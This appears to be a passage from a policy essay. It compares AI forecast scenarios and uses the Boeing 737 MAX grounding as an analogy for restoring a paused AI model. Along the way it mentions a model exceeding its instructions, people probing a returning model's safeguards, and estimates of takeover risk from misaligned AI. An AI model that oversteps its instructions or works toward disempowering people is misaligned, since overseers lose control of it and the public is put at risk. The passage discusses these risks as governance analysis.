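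Slow adoption is less reassuring for security. Attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, without staff training or committee approval, whereas maintainers took an average of two weeks to repair each serious weakness that Mythos found. If three generations of hacking ability arrived together, attackers could get much further ahead before defenders caught up. This is a strong reason to give defenders access first, and to help them repair weaknesses as well as find them.

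### What AI 2040 and other scenarios predict

The forecasts in the following scenarios have not yet come true or failed. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A and predicts what would happen if governments carried it out, but it does not predict that they will. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, progress pauses there, and a careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040. The authors think this scenario is unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox estimate its probability at 5–20%, while Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives 3–15%.

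The largest predicted change is in jobs. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. Hamamoto, who read a version with later corrections, reports that employment falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Hamamoto also has the dividend starting at $45,000 a person in 2032, while Astral Codex Ten has it starting at $25,000 in 2033. The exact figures matter much less than whether most paid work could disappear within a few years of AI matching top experts.

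How quickly held-back systems would come into use depends on whether AI would speed up its own adoption. Firms adopt AI slowly today because people have to customise it, check it and redesign work around it. An AI as capable as the best human experts could do much of that itself, which would make past adoption rates a poor guide. It could not so easily change licensing laws or persuade hospital patients to trust it. Kokotajlo partly accepts this and expects social change to be slower than the speed of AI alone would suggest, because people would still think at their usual pace.

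*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, describes a milder change than Plan A, over a shorter period. Its most extreme scenario has GDP 32% higher by 2030. Employment moves from cognitive occupations to all the others, where wages grow faster than they would have without AI. Office workers in this forecast have to find a different kind of job, while in Plan A most people eventually stop working for pay. Both could be right, since Anthropic's scenarios end before Plan A's greatest changes begin.

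Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic about cyber defence. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said he mostly expected defenders to beat criminals and terrorists if they had better AI and more money. Biological weapons were an exception, because one person might release a pathogen that no amount of money could stop in time. Glasswing supports his forecast outside biology, since well-funded defenders found thousands of weaknesses. But Plan A would make AI widely available, and organisations that cannot install today's patches would need more than a better model. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches. If AI could also test and install them safely on a city hall's old computers, the forecast would be much more plausible.

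Plan A's boldest ideas concern public institutions. Its scenario includes trustworthy AI forecasters that help voters, politicians and journalists judge what a policy would do. Around 2040 in the scenario, governments give AI the final say over a few critical matters, so that it could refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons during a coup. Elected leaders continue to make ordinary policy. Kokotajlo expects today's political factions to collapse and new ones to form around questions that nobody is arguing about yet.

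The scenario behind these predictions generously assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the authors expect politicians, by 2028, to adopt the AI safety community's view of the race with China, and that they overlook the possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies. Plan A is supposed to lead to better public decisions, but governments would have to make several very good ones before it could begin.

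The case for Plan A is that the alternatives look worse. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% if companies race at nearly full speed, according to Hamamoto. Lifland has very little confidence in the exact numbers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because it has already returned to service, under published conditions and with a known result. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it false readings. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared it to fly again 20 months later.

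| Part of the return | What happened with the 737 MAX | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Design changes | MCAS now compares two sensors, and pilots can always overpower it | Retraining the model or adding classifiers |
| Training | Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator | Teaching customers what has changed |
| Inspection | Airlines had to modify each grounded aircraft, test its sensors and fly it without passengers | Checking every service that runs the model |
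| National decisions | European regulators did their own review and approved the aircraft two months after the FAA | Separate tests by national AI institutes |

Pilot training is the part of the 737 MAX's return to service that AI developers have copied least. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crews in Indonesia did not know what was pushing the plane's nose down. A company that changes its classifiers without telling customers leaves them in a similar position, though usually with much less at stake.

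The separate national decisions were useful because the crashes had damaged trust in the FAA, which had let Boeing do much of the original safety checking itself. European regulators added their own condition letting pilots silence a distracting false alarm. China was the first large country to ground the aircraft, and its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Trade disputes with the United States may have lengthened that delay, so a later approval does not always mean a more careful review.

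Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing fixed the fault that had caused the crashes, but this did not ensure that everything else Boeing made was safe. In April 2021, airlines parked dozens of 737 MAX aircraft because of an unrelated electrical problem. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded that version again and let each aircraft return to service only after an inspection.

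The comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX fails first because the fault in an AI model is harder to diagnose. Investigators traced the crashes to a sensor and a piece of software called MCAS, and engineers could rewrite the software and show how it would behave. Nobody can yet identify the part of a model that makes it exceed its instructions. People will also look for ways around a returning model's safeguards as soon as it is back in use, whereas nobody was trying to make MCAS fail.

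Airlines had to check the grounded aircraft one by one because each had its own wiring and repair history. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a developer can correct all of them within minutes, but any fault it misses is also in every copy. The 737 MAX also remained the same type of aircraft during its 20-month grounding, whereas an AI company might have trained two successors to a model in that time.

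National bans protect people less from AI than from aircraft. China could keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace for as long as it liked. It could also block an American AI service, but someone abroad could still use the model to attack Chinese computers.

Aviation also has an agreed safety standard. The FAA limits the risk of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project compares this with its own example of a limit for AI companies, a 1% risk of permanent human disempowerment or extinction per month. Spread evenly over the hours in a month, that is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident would be far worse. The group reaches its example by supposing that the United States, acting alone and staying ahead of China, could limit the total risk to about 40%, then spreading that risk over three companies and the months of very fast progress.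 It warns that even 1% a month might be extremely difficult to achieve.
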